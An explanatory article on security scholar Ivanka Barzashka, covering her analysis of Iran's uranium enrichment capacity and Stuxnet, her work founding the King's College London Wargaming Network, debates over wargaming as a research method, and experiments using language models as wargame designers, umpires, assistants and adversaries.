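# Ivanka Barzashka on wargaming, AI and strategic stability

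## Barzashka's path from nuclear analysis to the King's Wargaming Network

Ivanka Barzashka is a security scholar and entrepreneur who works on wargaming, the practice of studying conflict by having people play it out. She began as an analyst of Iran's nuclear programme, then helped found the Wargaming Network at King's College London and held its senior posts from 2018 to 2022. She also co-founded Strand Analytica, a defence technology company. Since 2019 she has argued in her writing for wargaming as a research method, and for combining artificial intelligence with human players under ethical oversight. Both arguments bear on deterrence and on escalation, in which a conflict becomes more intense or widens, up to the use of nuclear weapons.

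### What a wargame is

A wargame is a structured exercise in which people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences. Philip Sabin, the professor of strategic studies who later launched the network with Barzashka, described it more briefly in King's College London's *Wargaming marches towards the mainstream* (2018) as "a simulation of conflict without the actual use of force".

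An analytical wargame is designed to answer a research or policy question, whereas many other wargames teach or train. Suppose a defence ministry wants to know whether sending missile defences to a threatened ally would make a rival back off or strike sooner. The designers write a scenario that forces the choice, recruit players (officers, officials, academics) and divide them into teams representing the governments involved. Each team reads its briefing, argues about what to do and submits a move. Umpires, rules or software then determine the results of the moves, a step called adjudication. The teams receive the new situation and move again. Note-takers record the players' moves and reasons, and after the last turn the analysts use that record to address the original question.

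Unlike in a wargame, nobody makes decisions while a computer simulation runs. Its builders write the rules of behaviour in advance, and the software calculates the results, thousands of times if necessary. That suits questions such as how many interceptors will hit. A wargame is slow and expensive to repeat, and different players may act differently, but players can make choices that no modeller anticipated. Simulations and wargames are often combined. For example, the UK's Strategic Command bought a commercial simulation package for wargaming and analysis, which it announced in *New wargaming and analysis software for Defence*.

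### Iran's enrichment capacity

Barzashka trained in physics and international relations, according to her biography at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Her first published work was on how quickly Iran could enrich uranium, her speciality at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a research organisation in Washington.

On 25 September 2009 Western leaders accused Iran of building a secret enrichment plant in a mountain near Qom, now called Fordow. FAS almost at once put an online calculator on its website, designed under Barzashka's coordination, so that non-specialists could work out what such a plant might produce. Natural uranium contains less than one percent of the isotope uranium-235, and a bomb needs about 90 percent. Centrifuges raise the concentration by spinning uranium gas, and analysts express the effort in separative work units (kg-SWU, here SWU for short). The standard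 formula is:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f), where V(x) = (2x − 1)·ln[x / (1 − x)]

According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Calculating Output of the New Iranian Uranium Enrichment Plant*, a simple bomb requires 27.8 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent. Producing that from natural uranium takes about 6,400 separative work units (SWU), or more than four years with 3,000 centrifuges that each provide roughly 0.5 SWU a year. Starting from the 3.5 percent enriched uranium that Iran already made at Natanz, its main plant, and accepting more waste would reduce the work to 1,328 SWU, which would take a little under a year.

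The answer therefore depends heavily on how much separative work one IR-1, Iran's first-generation centrifuge, does in a year. Earlier estimates ranged from 1.4 to 3 SWU. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Figuring Out Fordow*, Barzashka's co-author Ivan Oelrich complained that the usual figure rested "at best, on hearsay, and, at worst, circular citations". He and Barzashka instead used reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors record how much uranium enters and leaves the machines, how enriched it is, and how many machines are running. Because the same amount of uranium-235 must leave the machines as enters them, they could calculate its concentration in the waste, which was 0.46 percent. The formula then gave the total separative work, which they divided by the number of machines and the length of the period, November 2008 to October 2009, to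 get 0.44 SWU per machine per year.

Barzashka and Oelrich applied that figure to Fordow's planned 3,000 machines in Nuclear Engineering International. The plant would need nearly a century to make one year's fuel for an ordinary power reactor, and more than 3.4 years to make enough material for one bomb from natural uranium. Starting with uranium already enriched to reactor grade would cut the time for a bomb to a year, which is long enough for inspectors to notice that the uranium was missing. They concluded that Fordow was too small for either purpose and made sense only as one of several sites. They had published that conclusion in the Bulletin on 23 November 2009, and six days later Iran declared plans for ten more plants. The declaration fits their conclusion, but Iran made it under diplomatic pressure, so it is weak evidence of what Iran intended when it began building Fordow.

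David Albright and Paul Brannan of the Institute for Science and International Security, another Washington research group, objected within a week. In *Critique of Recent Bulletin of Atomic Scientists article* (2009), they estimated that making a first bomb from natural uranium would take roughly one year. They thought 1.0 to 1.5 SWU reasonable for new machines and said 15 to 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium was enough for a weapon, depending on the design. In *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow*, Barzashka defended the larger quantity, arguing that a bomb with less uranium needs a more sophisticated design, which takes longer to develop and would almost certainly need a test that everyone would notice.

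The critics also tested the 0.44 figure against Natanz's known output. Albright and Brannan (2009), in *Further Comments Regarding the BAS Article on Fordow*, multiplied it by the 3,936 machines running in early November and got enough separative work for 704 kg of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride a year, assuming 0.4 percent in the waste. Natanz was producing about 996 kg a year. Barzashka and Oelrich (2009), in *Response to Critiques Against Fordow Analysis*, answered that the comparison mixed incompatible inputs. Putting the waste at 0.46 percent raises the predicted output to about 770 kg, which closes only about a quarter of the gap. They attributed the rest to the machine count and the production figure. The number of machines had fallen from 4,920 in May, so the November count understated the average, and the production figure came from Iranian logbooks, which tended to overstate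 output. Independently calibrated measurements showed that performance had risen slightly over the year, from 0.43 to 0.49.

This seems a good defence of 0.44 as a measurement, but the critics had stronger arguments on two other points. They noticed that some of the Fordow timelines assumed waste containing 0.25 percent uranium-235, a typical target for a commercial plant, rather than the 0.46 percent in Iran's actual waste. By the formula, one bomb's worth takes about 5,800 SWU at 0.25 percent and 4,450 at 0.46 percent, a difference of a year at Fordow. The 3.4 years in the magazine article matches the 0.46 percent case. The critics also argued that Iran was learning, so Natanz's past performance would understate Fordow's future performance. Barzashka and Oelrich accepted that their forecast, unlike their measurement, would fail if Iran made sudden large improvements.

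By February 2010 the gap had narrowed. Albright and a colleague put the average IR-1 at Natanz between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU, and Joshua Pollack declared a truce in Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010). He listed the FAS range as 0.44 to 0.88, with the upper end marked highly unlikely. The new estimates were well below the older ones of 2 or 3, and Barzashka's was at the bottom of the new range.

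Her next report weakened the forecast for Fordow. In January 2011 she calculated that Iran's centrifuges had performed 60 percent better in 2010 than in 2009, according to Eurasia Review's *Report Shows Iran Improved Uranium Enrichment In 2010*. That would raise the 2009 figure to about 0.7 SWU. The report contradicted US Secretary of State Hillary Clinton, who had just said that the programme "has been slowed down". Barzashka estimated that Iran would need five months to almost a year for one crude weapon, but doubted that this was a viable route to one, according to GPS Daily's *Iran has boosted atomic bomb ability*. She used inspection data for this report, as she had in 2009 when she argued that experts were overestimating Iran's capability. Her figures no longer describe Iran's programme, since military strikes in June 2025 and from February to April 2026 destroyed most of the country's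 nuclear assets, as Stricker and Dubowitz report in *Iran's Nuclear Enrichment Progress*.

### The Stuxnet essay

Clinton credited sanctions for the supposed slowdown. Many others credited Stuxnet, a computer worm that interfered with the centrifuges at Natanz and is generally attributed to the United States and Israel. Barzashka (2013) examined the worm's impact in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, an essay from her graduate studies published in the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank. She found the evidence of that impact circumstantial and inconclusive. She argued that the 2009 version was neither very effective nor well timed, and that in hindsight it may have been a net benefit to Tehran.

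Barzashka again checked public claims against the IAEA's physical inventory. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* reports that the security firm Kaspersky Lab had suggested Stuxnet set the programme back five years or more, and that Albright's institute thought the worm had probably destroyed about 1,000 of 9,000 centrifuges. Barzashka found that enrichment performance had risen year on year, including in the months when Stuxnet was supposedly destroying centrifuges. She reasoned that Iran benefited because it learned from the attack to protect its facilities better, while foreign governments relaxed in the belief that the programme had suffered a major setback.

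Warrick reported in *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* that IAEA cameras had recorded Iran dismantling more than a tenth of the plant's centrifuges between late 2009 and spring 2010, then bringing in hundreds of replacements. Iran's president admitted to trouble with "a limited number" of centrifuges. PBS (2011) carried an assessment that monthly output had grown, but that only about 60 percent of the installed centrifuges were enriching and production was well below what analysts had expected by then.

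These facts are compatible with Barzashka's data. The disagreement is over what to compare Iran's output with. It did not fall from the previous year, but it may well have been lower than it would have been without the worm. Barzashka granted that growth might otherwise have been faster, and inventory data cannot rule that out. If the worm was already doing damage in 2009, some of the improvement in 2010 would also be recovery from it. Later opinion remains divided. *The troubling Stuxnet effect*, a 2015 opinion article in The Christian Science Monitor, held that the worm delayed enrichment long enough for diplomats to reach that year's nuclear deal. On the other side, the Cato Institute cites Barzashka and Jon Lindsay of the University of Toronto, who accepted at most a temporary slowdown, and notes that Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013.

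The case against a lasting setback looks strong. The claim that Iran benefited overall is much more speculative, because it depends on things inspectors don't measure, namely what Iranian officials learned and what foreign governments would have done if they had been more worried.

### The Wargaming Network

Barzashka's later research dealt mostly with that second kind of question, how governments choose under threat. Her doctorate at King's College London was on missile defence strategy. She finished it between the network's launch, when King's still listed her as Ms, and December 2022, when she lectured there as Dr Barzashka. Before the launch, she also led the development of a new strategic gaming method in a King's project on nuclear deterrence and stability.

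The network opened in December 2018 with a lecture by Peter Perla, a leading American wargaming expert. *New Wargaming Network launched at King's* (King's College London, 2018) attributes the timing to a revival of interest in wargames among American and British officials, who faced renewed competition between major powers. Sabin had taught a graduate wargaming module at King's since 2003. The network aimed to develop wargaming as a method of inquiry as well as teaching. Barzashka said at the launch that the rigorous use of wargaming still faced "important theoretical and practical challenges".

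Accounts of the founding differ slightly. King's event pages from the early years call Barzashka the founder, and its 2018 and 2021 announcements date the network to 2018. Its current page, King's College London's *Wargaming Network*, gives 2017, which may refer to preparatory work, and names five founders: Sabin, Barzashka, James W. E. Smith, Aggie Hirst and Anna Nettleship. "Co-founder" is probably the safest description of Barzashka, who was certainly in charge for most of the first four years. The speaker biography in Only the Best Events' *Powering the Future of Wargaming* lists her as co-director with Sabin in 2018–2019, director in 2019–2020, and managing director from 2020 to 2022, with David Banks as academic director. She handled strategy, fundraising, partnerships and staff. Banks is still academic director, and Nettleship is now managing director, according to King's College London.

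The only funder on record is the Carnegie Corporation of New York, an American foundation. King's College London's *Wargaming to inform UK and NATO defence and security policy* (2020) names it as sponsor of a five-year project, led by Barzashka, on how political and technological change affects decisions in crisis and war. It does not name the foundation as sponsor of the whole network. Within the project, Barzashka worked on two analytical methods, described in a King's College London event programme. One examined escalation and nuclear risk in Europe. The other was meant to help NATO develop a theory of success for "grey-zone" conflicts, which stay below open war but still carry nuclear risks. A theory of success explains why a strategy should achieve its aim against an opponent who adapts.

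Much of the network's other work under Barzashka went into building an audience and a curriculum. It ran public lectures on subjects including cyber operations and nuclear stability. In 2021 its parent department, the School of Security Studies, started a wargaming education programme that included a master's module convened by Banks and Hirst. Barzashka argued for the field in a Bulletin article in 2019, gave evidence to Parliament in 2020 and presented integrity standards with Banks in 2021. An independent review of King's research groups in 2020 called the network "one of the more active", and the school made wargaming a priority area for growth. Both judgments are reported in Barzashka's speaker biography, so they were probably selected because they are favourable.

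By December 2022 she had left the directorship and was chief executive of Strand Analytica, a US-UK start-up she co-founded to build wargaming technology for national security and defence. She has therefore had a commercial interest in the methods she recommends since at least then. She was still chief executive in 2023. Her undated Bulletin biography describes her as chief executive and board chair of a multinational defence technology start-up, presumably the same company. It also mentions projects she led for the Office for Net Assessment and Challenge, the part of the UK Ministry of Defence that assesses how rivals' strengths, weaknesses and strategies would interact over time.

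## Wargaming as a research method

In March 2019 Barzashka published two companion articles in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *Wargaming: How to turn vogue into science* and *Five theoretical challenges for analytical wargaming*. She thought professional wargamers had made good progress in techniques and applications, but that the field needed more theoretical and practical work. Her five challenges concern what people can know through an analytical wargame and how they can know it, and she put the purpose of the game first.

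The purpose of a wargame determines how much evidence it has to supply. A general can learn from a single game that a plan has a flaw, if an opponent finds it. A minister who wants to know whether a new weapon makes war more likely needs games with and without the weapon, and enough of each to distinguish its effect from chance.

Other writers have found similar weaknesses. In *Integrating the Art and Science of Wargaming*, a March 2023 article for the security website Lawfare, Goldblum and Reddie argued that most wargames are descriptive or correlational studies, which cannot uncover the causal relationships policymakers hope to understand. According to an article in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, the US Department of Defense still lacks empirical research confirming that wargames improve how people think and solve problems. Wargamers often retell the story of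 the US Naval War College's games between the world wars, but the department has no basic case studies of why some countries learned from their games and others did not. According to War on the Rocks, games can also teach the wrong lesson by reinforcing what players already believed about the enemy.

Barzashka proposes making wargaming an academic discipline. Small expert communities have traditionally practised it, mostly in closed military settings, according to King's College London's *Security Studies Academics Outline New Wargaming Integrity and Ethics Standards* (2021). Closed work is hard for outsiders to check or build on. In 2021 she called for more fundamental research and more opportunities to teach and publish. Other research supports her account of the gaps. In *The Wargaming Guild*, a master's thesis at Georgetown University, Judge (2019) noted that the field had no widely recognised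 journal of its own. Judge also reviewed a RAND Corporation survey of 21 American wargaming centres and found that almost none had a step for evaluating whether a game had succeeded. In *Wargaming for International Relations Research*, Lin-Greenberg, Pauly and Schneider (2022) still thought that political scientists had little guidance on how to use the method.

### Barzashka's two methods

The University of Oxford's *Gaming integrated deterrence and defence* describes a three-year study of the changing character of conflict between NATO and Russia, for which Barzashka directed a series of games at King's College London and the UK Defence Academy in 2017 and 2018. Her method for studying escalation in Europe, one of two methods listed in King's College London's *King's Scholarship*, probably came out of that study. Her wider research on how disruptive technologies affect nuclear risk combined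 wargaming with qualitative analysis and quantitative modelling. From two of the gaming events she drew what the Oxford announcement calls "evidence-based propositions" on nuclear risk, deterrence and escalation. "Propositions" seems the right word, since two events can suggest how escalation happens but provide very little evidence of how often it does.

The other method concerns NATO's theory of success in grey-zone conflicts. In 2020, King's College London reported Barzashka's view that wargaming could both develop and test such theories, but that the methods for doing so were underdeveloped. A King's Wargaming Network event listing credits her with new methods that combine wargaming with decision analysis, which compares options by their possible outcomes, and risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how bad those outcomes are. The combination suits this question because players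 can come up with responses an analyst would not have thought of, and the analyst can then weigh them more systematically than players under time pressure.

What researchers hold fixed, vary and record in a wargame depends on their question. In a 2025 talk, *Admitting what we know & knowing what that means*, Banks gave a scheme that fits both of Barzashka's questions, although Barzashka's own designs may have differed from it. To study a causal process such as escalation, Banks would pick a scenario in which the suspected causes are strongly present. She would fix some of the rules and leave the rest to the judgment of expert umpires. Analysts would record the conditions, stages and effects of the process, and could then infer how several factors combine to produce escalation.

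To evaluate strategies, Banks would use a typical scenario and rigid rules. Rigid rules keep the adjudication the same when the strategy changes, so a different result is less likely to come from an umpire's change of mind. The record of players' decisions and their outcomes can support a conclusion about how a strategy fared against these opponents in this scenario, but it doesn't establish whether the strategy would work in another crisis.

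### An illustration with eight games

In an invented example, researchers run the same crisis game eight times, with new players each time. In four of the games, picked at random, the players have a new technology. Everything else in the design stays the same. Three of the four games with the technology escalate, compared with one of the four without it.

This apparently strong effect could be due to chance. If the technology made no difference, the same four games would have escalated anyway. There are 70 equally likely ways to choose which four of the eight games get the technology. In 16 of them, the technology group contains exactly three of the escalating games (four ways to choose the three, times four ways to choose the fourth from the games that did not escalate). In one more, it contains all four. A split at least this lopsided in this direction would therefore arise by chance in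 17 of 70 arrangements, or about 24 percent.

Researchers commonly want that figure below 5 percent. With eight games, only a perfect split would achieve this, with escalation in all four games that include the technology and none of the four that don't (1 in 70, or 1.4 percent). If the technology really tripled the chance of escalation, from 25 to 75 percent, a perfect split would still occur only about one time in ten (0.75⁸ ≈ 0.10). Eight games would usually miss even a very large effect, so a failure to find one would be poor evidence that the technology is safe.

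More games would help. If the proportions stayed the same over 16 games (six of eight against two of eight), the probability of such a result by chance would fall to 6.6 percent, and over 24 games it would fall to 2 percent. Few sponsors would pay for 24 plays of an elaborate wargame with senior officials, but researchers can run simpler games in large numbers. In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a cyber-nuclear wargame with 580 players to explore whether uncertainty about new technology leads to pre-emption or restraint, and whether certainty leads to more aggressive attacks on an enemy's forces. They call the design quasi-experimental, meaning that it compares conditions without all the controls of a true experiment. The number of players in such games can overstate the sample size, because a team that decides together counts as one observation.

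Repetition reduces the role of chance, but it does not correct errors that all the games share. If the umpires believe that the technology is destabilising, they may rule accordingly in every game. The choice of players can also bias every game. A good analytical game needs people whose expertise and demographics mirror those of real decision-makers, according to PolicyEd, a public policy education site. Banks interviewed professional designers about the experts they use as players, umpires and advisers. In *Wargaming research*, a summary of his papers, he reports that the designers worried about how experts were selected but were unable and unwilling to fix it, and dealt only with bias during the game. Comparing games played by students, officials and former ministers would show whether experience changes the choices, but no number of games can show what a head of government would do in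 a real nuclear crisis, because even perfectly matched players know that nobody will die.

The design of a game can matter as much as who plays it. In the 1950s, mathematicians and social scientists at RAND, an American defence research organisation, built separate games about the Cold War. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) reports that the mathematicians were quick to launch nuclear weapons in their game, while the social scientists showed restraint in theirs. It identifies the realism of the social scientists' game, which engaged the players' emotions, as the key difference between the designs. The players also came from different professions, so the comparison does not isolate the cause. Still, repeating only one of the games many times would have given a consistent and possibly misleading answer.

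### Integrity and ethics

Barzashka and Banks presented their recommendations on integrity and ethics at the US Connections conference, a meeting of professional wargamers, in June 2021. They started from the view that established academic principles should shape the new discipline. Barzashka said that excellence in research and teaching with wargames requires people to understand those principles and how they apply, implement them, and act when behaviour falls short. This is more a framework for standards than a set of standards, and an ethics committee could not use it to decide whether a particular game should go ahead.

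Banks said that instructors often see educational games as fun, team-building activities and fail to consider the ethical issues. One of his examples was requiring university students to take part in immersive games that represent conflict. King's College London reports this as a dilemma for educators and gives no rule on consent, but a student who would lose marks by leaving has not freely agreed to stay. Consent matters because games can have lasting effects, as the RAND games did on defence intellectuals who had to confront the consequences of using nuclear weapons. The immersion that makes players' choices more believable can also distress them, so a researcher cannot simply maximise it.

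The King's report of the recommendations mentions neither sponsors' influence nor the release of designs and data. Barzashka's call for more publication would make wargaming somewhat more open, but other researchers would need the scenario, rules and record of moves to repeat a game, and a published article may contain none of these. Leaving out sponsors' influence seems more serious. According to PolicyEd, organisations have changed a game's rules to influence the outcome and leaked results that helped their cause. Judge cites Kathleen McCabe's study of the US armed services' "Title 10" wargames, which found that the services' interests significantly influenced the games' focus and objectives.

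British defence has since adopted more detailed procedures. The Defence Experimentation and Wargaming Hub, which the UK's Strategic Command opened in March 2024, sets them out in *The Analysis-Led Wargaming Framework* (2025). BAE Systems, a defence contractor, developed the original concept after reviewing the literature on what goes wrong in wargames. Before designing a game, staff must agree on a research question and confirm that a game can address it. They then write hypotheses or expectations and a plan for capturing and analysing data, and test the game in trial plays. They also assess ethics and "vicarious trauma", the harm that second-hand exposure to distressing events can cause. The final report includes caveats about the quality of the evidence.

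This covers much of what Barzashka asked for, though the document doesn't credit her or the network. The document does less to protect independence. The commissioner of a wargame approves both the game model and the analysis plan, then sees the preliminary findings "for validation and feedback" before the final report. This lets the commissioner catch factual errors, but also press for a more convenient conclusion. Publishing the analysis plan in advance, or giving an outsider the raw record, would be a better safeguard where secrecy allows.

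### Craft or science

Many wargamers doubt that their work can be a science. Judge surveys the dispute. Peter Perla, who gave the network's opening lecture, has called wargaming more an art than a science. Robert Rubel described it in 2006 as a craft, in which a few experienced designers work by rules of thumb. When Elizabeth Bartels surveyed professional wargamers in 2017, most favoured the artistic view. Judge compared the field's procedures with the traits of the arts and of the sciences, and concluded that wargaming is closer to an art.

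Perla argues that a wargame cannot be duplicated like a laboratory experiment, because two games with the same rules and even the same players will unfold differently. A game also doesn't measure or prove anything by itself. On this view, people who ask for statistics misunderstand the purpose of wargaming, which is to generate possibilities, expose vulnerabilities and immerse players in a problem. Judge adds that designers can end up following standard procedures without thinking, which stifles the creativity that good games need.

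Statistical methods are designed for processes that turn out differently each time, and the eight-game example could not work without such variation, so the variation between games is a weaker objection than it looks. Cost is a more serious obstacle. Judge's comparison describes how wargamers currently behave, and Barzashka's complaint is that current practice needs to improve. Rubel also wanted the craft to become a professional society with a formal discipline.

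The artistic view also creates a problem for analytical games. Judge proposes measuring success by customer feedback, as with other creative work, but a sponsor may be happiest with a game that confirms its existing plan. If a government is going to act on the findings, someone has to be able to say that a game was wrong even when its sponsor liked it.

Banks, who is not an opponent of the discipline, offers a better objection. He argues in *Wargaming research* that experimental standards strip away most of what is distinctive about wargames. He lists five distinctive features: wargames represent something, human players make consequential decisions, someone adjudicates, the players are immersed, and each game has a bespoke design. Experiments need tight controls and many repetitions, but most professional wargames have loose rules and are run only a few times. Banks still rejects the claim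 that an art can't be evaluated systematically, because that would leave only intuition and community norms to judge it by.

Banks considers causal experiments only one form of scientific inference. A researcher can also explain in detail why a single game ended as it did, identify a mechanism that might operate elsewhere, or use a game to organise scattered facts into one framework. According to the European Leadership Network's *Play to prevent* (2025), the 1983 American wargame Proud Prophet ended in a simulated nuclear exchange and helped move US policy away from the idea that nuclear escalation could be controlled. A single game like this can reveal a path to disaster that planners had dismissed, but not how probable that path is.

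Banks also argues that the experimental approach cannot explain wargaming's successes. This is less persuasive, because the evidence for those successes is thin and people may remember the games that came true and forget the rest. His main point, that the standard of evidence should depend on what the analyst claims to have learned, still seems the best answer to both camps. It also fits Barzashka's emphasis on purpose in 2019. Her case for a science of wargaming is strong if "science" means stating the claim, the method and the limits openly enough for others to challenge them, but it would be much weaker if every game had to be an experiment.

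Researchers can also combine wargames with surveys. Banks and colleagues began studying cyber conflict in 2016, when large-scale cyber operations had not yet occurred and there was little real data. They built two wargames, Island Intercept and Netwar, for students and national security professionals to play. The games yielded three profiles of how states and other groups might use cyber operations. The researchers then tested strategic preferences in a large survey experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. The survey provided a larger sample than the games, but its respondents were probably even less like national leaders than the players were.

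## Combining AI with human wargames, and the oversight it needs

Researchers who cannot get enough players can now turn to large language models, AI systems that are trained on text and can produce plans, arguments and moves in ordinary language. A model can play the same crisis hundreds of times at little cost. In *Seeking Strategic Advantage*, a December 2023 article in the RUSI Journal, Barzashka considers whether AI could replace human-driven wargames, and the alternative of integrating people and machines selectively to get the best of both. According to the journal's *Editor's Note*, Patrick Hinton argued in the same issue that military planning, including wargaming, remains essentially human despite useful AI aids.

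Barzashka published a second article on the subject that month. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2023) summarised its argument that combining AI's analytical power with the human creativity of wargaming promises an advantage in deterring or winning future wars. She means human-centred wargaming, in which human decisions remain the main thing observed, whatever software assists.

Selective integration means deciding which tasks to give to the software. Barzashka cites a June 2023 report on this by Anna Knack and Rosamund Powell of the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre. According to a summary in Kleiner's lecture slides, *Wargame* (2023), they consider narrow, repetitive jobs such as transcription, translation and drafting background material safe, but see playing the adversary or managing the game as high-risk. The more detailed proposals for each stage of a game come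 from other wargamers, not from Barzashka.

### Design and analysis

Designing a game takes a lot of writing. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) suggest that language models could draft scenarios, write the news that game staff use to put pressure on players, and prepare answers to players' likely questions. Designers could also have a model search a scenario for contradictions before anyone plays it.

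AI might also make scenarios less biased. In *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, Benjamin Jensen and two co-authors argue that designers tend to choose the worst case. If a game opens with China mobilised for war and American forces out of position, China always wins. Jensen and his co-authors would have AI write several openings, so that analysts could see which findings depend on the starting conditions. People would still have to choose the research question and check that the openings differ in ways that matter, because AI might only change the details of one story.

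The risk of using AI in a wargame depends largely on whether anyone can check the results. In Defense One's *Should I use AI in my wargame?*, Stephen Worman and Bryan Rooney of RAND consider AI relatively sound for well-understood topics, even with a new type of game, because analysts can compare the results with earlier work. They say researchers have studied nuclear escalation in some depth, but integrated deterrence remains poorly understood. Analysts have much less to compare the results with when a topic is poorly understood. Barzashka's question about NATO's theory of success in grey-zone conflicts is probably one of these riskier topics.

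Even sceptics see a use for AI in analysis after the game. Panda and Reddie suggest using models to search hundreds of pages of notes for recurring patterns and for moments when players' stated reasons didn't match their decisions. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, who all work in the wargaming department of the US Naval War College, are wary of AI elsewhere in a game but think it could help analysts report sooner (*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, 2025). Analysts can check any pattern the software finds against the original notes. It is harder to notice an important remark that the software misses, so someone should still read at least a sample of the notes in full.

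### Adjudication

Compton and colleagues worry most about adjudication. When a human umpire rules that an aircraft carrier survived a missile salvo, players can ask why and argue. People often accept a computer's ruling without question, a habit called automation bias, even though the ruling depends on uncertain assumptions about untested weapons and enemy behaviour. Players may also start trying to beat the program instead of the opponent. Compton and colleagues would rather run simulations before the game and let human umpires make the rulings, using tables of likely results.

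NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway tried language models in several roles, including umpire, in a wargame experiment called Frontlines of Rasputitsa. The centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes three phases. In the first, AI played an entire game alone and produced a coherent story, but with critical procedural failures. In the second, AI helped human players by explaining the rules, interpreting their intentions and adjudicating. It taught the rules well but applied them less accurately. For the third, the staff put the rules into a structured format, and the AI followed them significantly better.

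The centre published no error rates, and its staff had more practice by the third phase, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the format. The first phase seems more informative, since a reader could easily enjoy a fluent account of a battle without noticing that it broke the rules.

An October 2026 experiment does give error rates of a kind. In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) had two recent models, Anthropic's Opus 5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge 378 player actions from nine games. For each action, the judge turned the player's stated odds into a target number, and a 20-sided die decided the result. Epstein kept the die rolls fixed, so an outcome could change only if the ruling did. When the judge could only adjust a target taken from the rulebook, rerunning the same judge changed 3 to 6 percent of outcomes. When it set the target freely, rerunning it changed 14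 to 16 percent. Switching models added only about 3 percentage points, and nine games are too few to confirm even that. The procedure therefore seems to matter more than which of these two models is the judge.

Overall results can hide this instability. A panel of four AI judges changed 40 of the rulebook's 378 outcomes, but the number of successes changed by only 8, because 24 changes went one way and 16 the other. One published finding from the exercise rested on just 15 rulings. Epstein measured consistency, not correctness, and did not test human umpires on the same actions. Human umpires might also change one ruling in seven if they judged everything twice.

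### AI as assistant and adversary

AI can advise players during a wargame without replacing them. The CIA and In-Q-Tel, a technology investment firm that works with US intelligence agencies, tested this with Snow Globe, a program that uses language models to play open-ended wargames. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in April 2025 in which six people responded to a geopolitical crisis with help from AI assistants running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Players could choose from six assistant personalities, including a Pacifist that preferred the least aggressive option and an Aggressor that preferred the most aggressive.

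Players rated the experience 4.25 out of 5 on average. Three-quarters of those surveyed said the assistant had suggested a course of action they had not considered, and all agreed that it "seemed accurate". These figures are consistent with a survey of only four people, which would make them closer to anecdotes than to a measurement. An assistant can seem accurate without being so, and only one player, the most experienced at prompting AI, asked for its sources and reasoning.

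The project aims to support human experts rather than reproduce their expertise, which is close to Barzashka's selective integration. But an assistant that suggests options changes what the game measures. A game with assistants is more realistic if real officials would have the same help; otherwise, analysts need games without assistants for comparison.

Brennan and colleagues even regard hallucination, a language model's tendency to produce plausible falsehoods, as a benefit in wargames, because a model has to invent details about fictional countries. Invented details can cause trouble in a game about real countries. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had an AI play Russia against fifteen defence attachés and senior officers from twelve NATO countries. In the scenario, Russia had anchored a drilling platform in Norway's economic zone near Svalbard.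 *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) identifies the model as "ChatGPT 4.0", which was already old when the game was played.

The AI kept a coherent strategy over several turns, combining armed coast guard vessels, export cuts and staged media footage. Its moves divided the allies over how firmly to respond. However, the attachés and four outside Russia specialists noted weaknesses. The AI never made a nuclear threat or a disproportionate move, and several reviewers found it more rational than the real Kremlin. The instructions penalised escalation, so it is unclear how much of this caution came from the model. The AI also offered Poland better terms for liquefied natural gas, which Russia does not export to Poland.

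It was unclear whether one of the AI's legal claims was a bluff or a mistake. The AI declared a "Scientific Safety Zone" under the 1974 SOLAS Convention, a treaty on safety at sea, but the Latvian attaché pointed out that the treaty does not provide for such zones. Wolfe counts this as an error, but elsewhere credits the AI, apparently for the same episode, with fabricating a legal framework that forced the allies to debate how to answer it. A human playing Russia could have said afterwards which it was. In its short rationales, the AI mostly described what a move accomplished, not why it had chosen that move over others.

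### Replacing the players

The practical case for AI players is strong. According to CSIS, a typical analytical wargame for the US government costs hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. Senior officers can rarely spare a day for one, and Russian or Chinese participants with government connections are even harder to recruit. With AI players, students could practise against a simulated enemy, and analysts could run many short games instead of a single expensive one. Saved prompts and data would also make a game easier to repeat. One of Jensen's co-authors works for Scale AI, an AI company, but the costs and scheduling problems are real regardless.

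*Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) notes that an AI system can also play millions of rounds and discover strategies that people would never have time to find. Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory planned to open a GenWar Lab in 2026 that would include AI-only scenarios, according to Cyberwarzone's *AI Decision-Making in Strategic Planning*.

In an early direct comparison of language models with experts, *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same wargame to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The players advised the US president in a fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near the Taiwan Strait. In the first move, they recommended rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. The researchers randomly varied how accurate the weapon was and how well its crew had trained. In the second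 move, the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and the players had to respond to a China that wanted either to escalate or to keep the status quo. Each model simulated teams of six, including their discussions, in 80 games for each version of the instructions.

The models resembled the experts in some ways. Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, while the more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o did so for 10 and 9. "About as often" means that the researchers found no statistically significant difference, though with 48 human teams they could have missed some moderate ones. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also matched the human games on all three experimental questions. China's posture affected the players' choices, while the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect.

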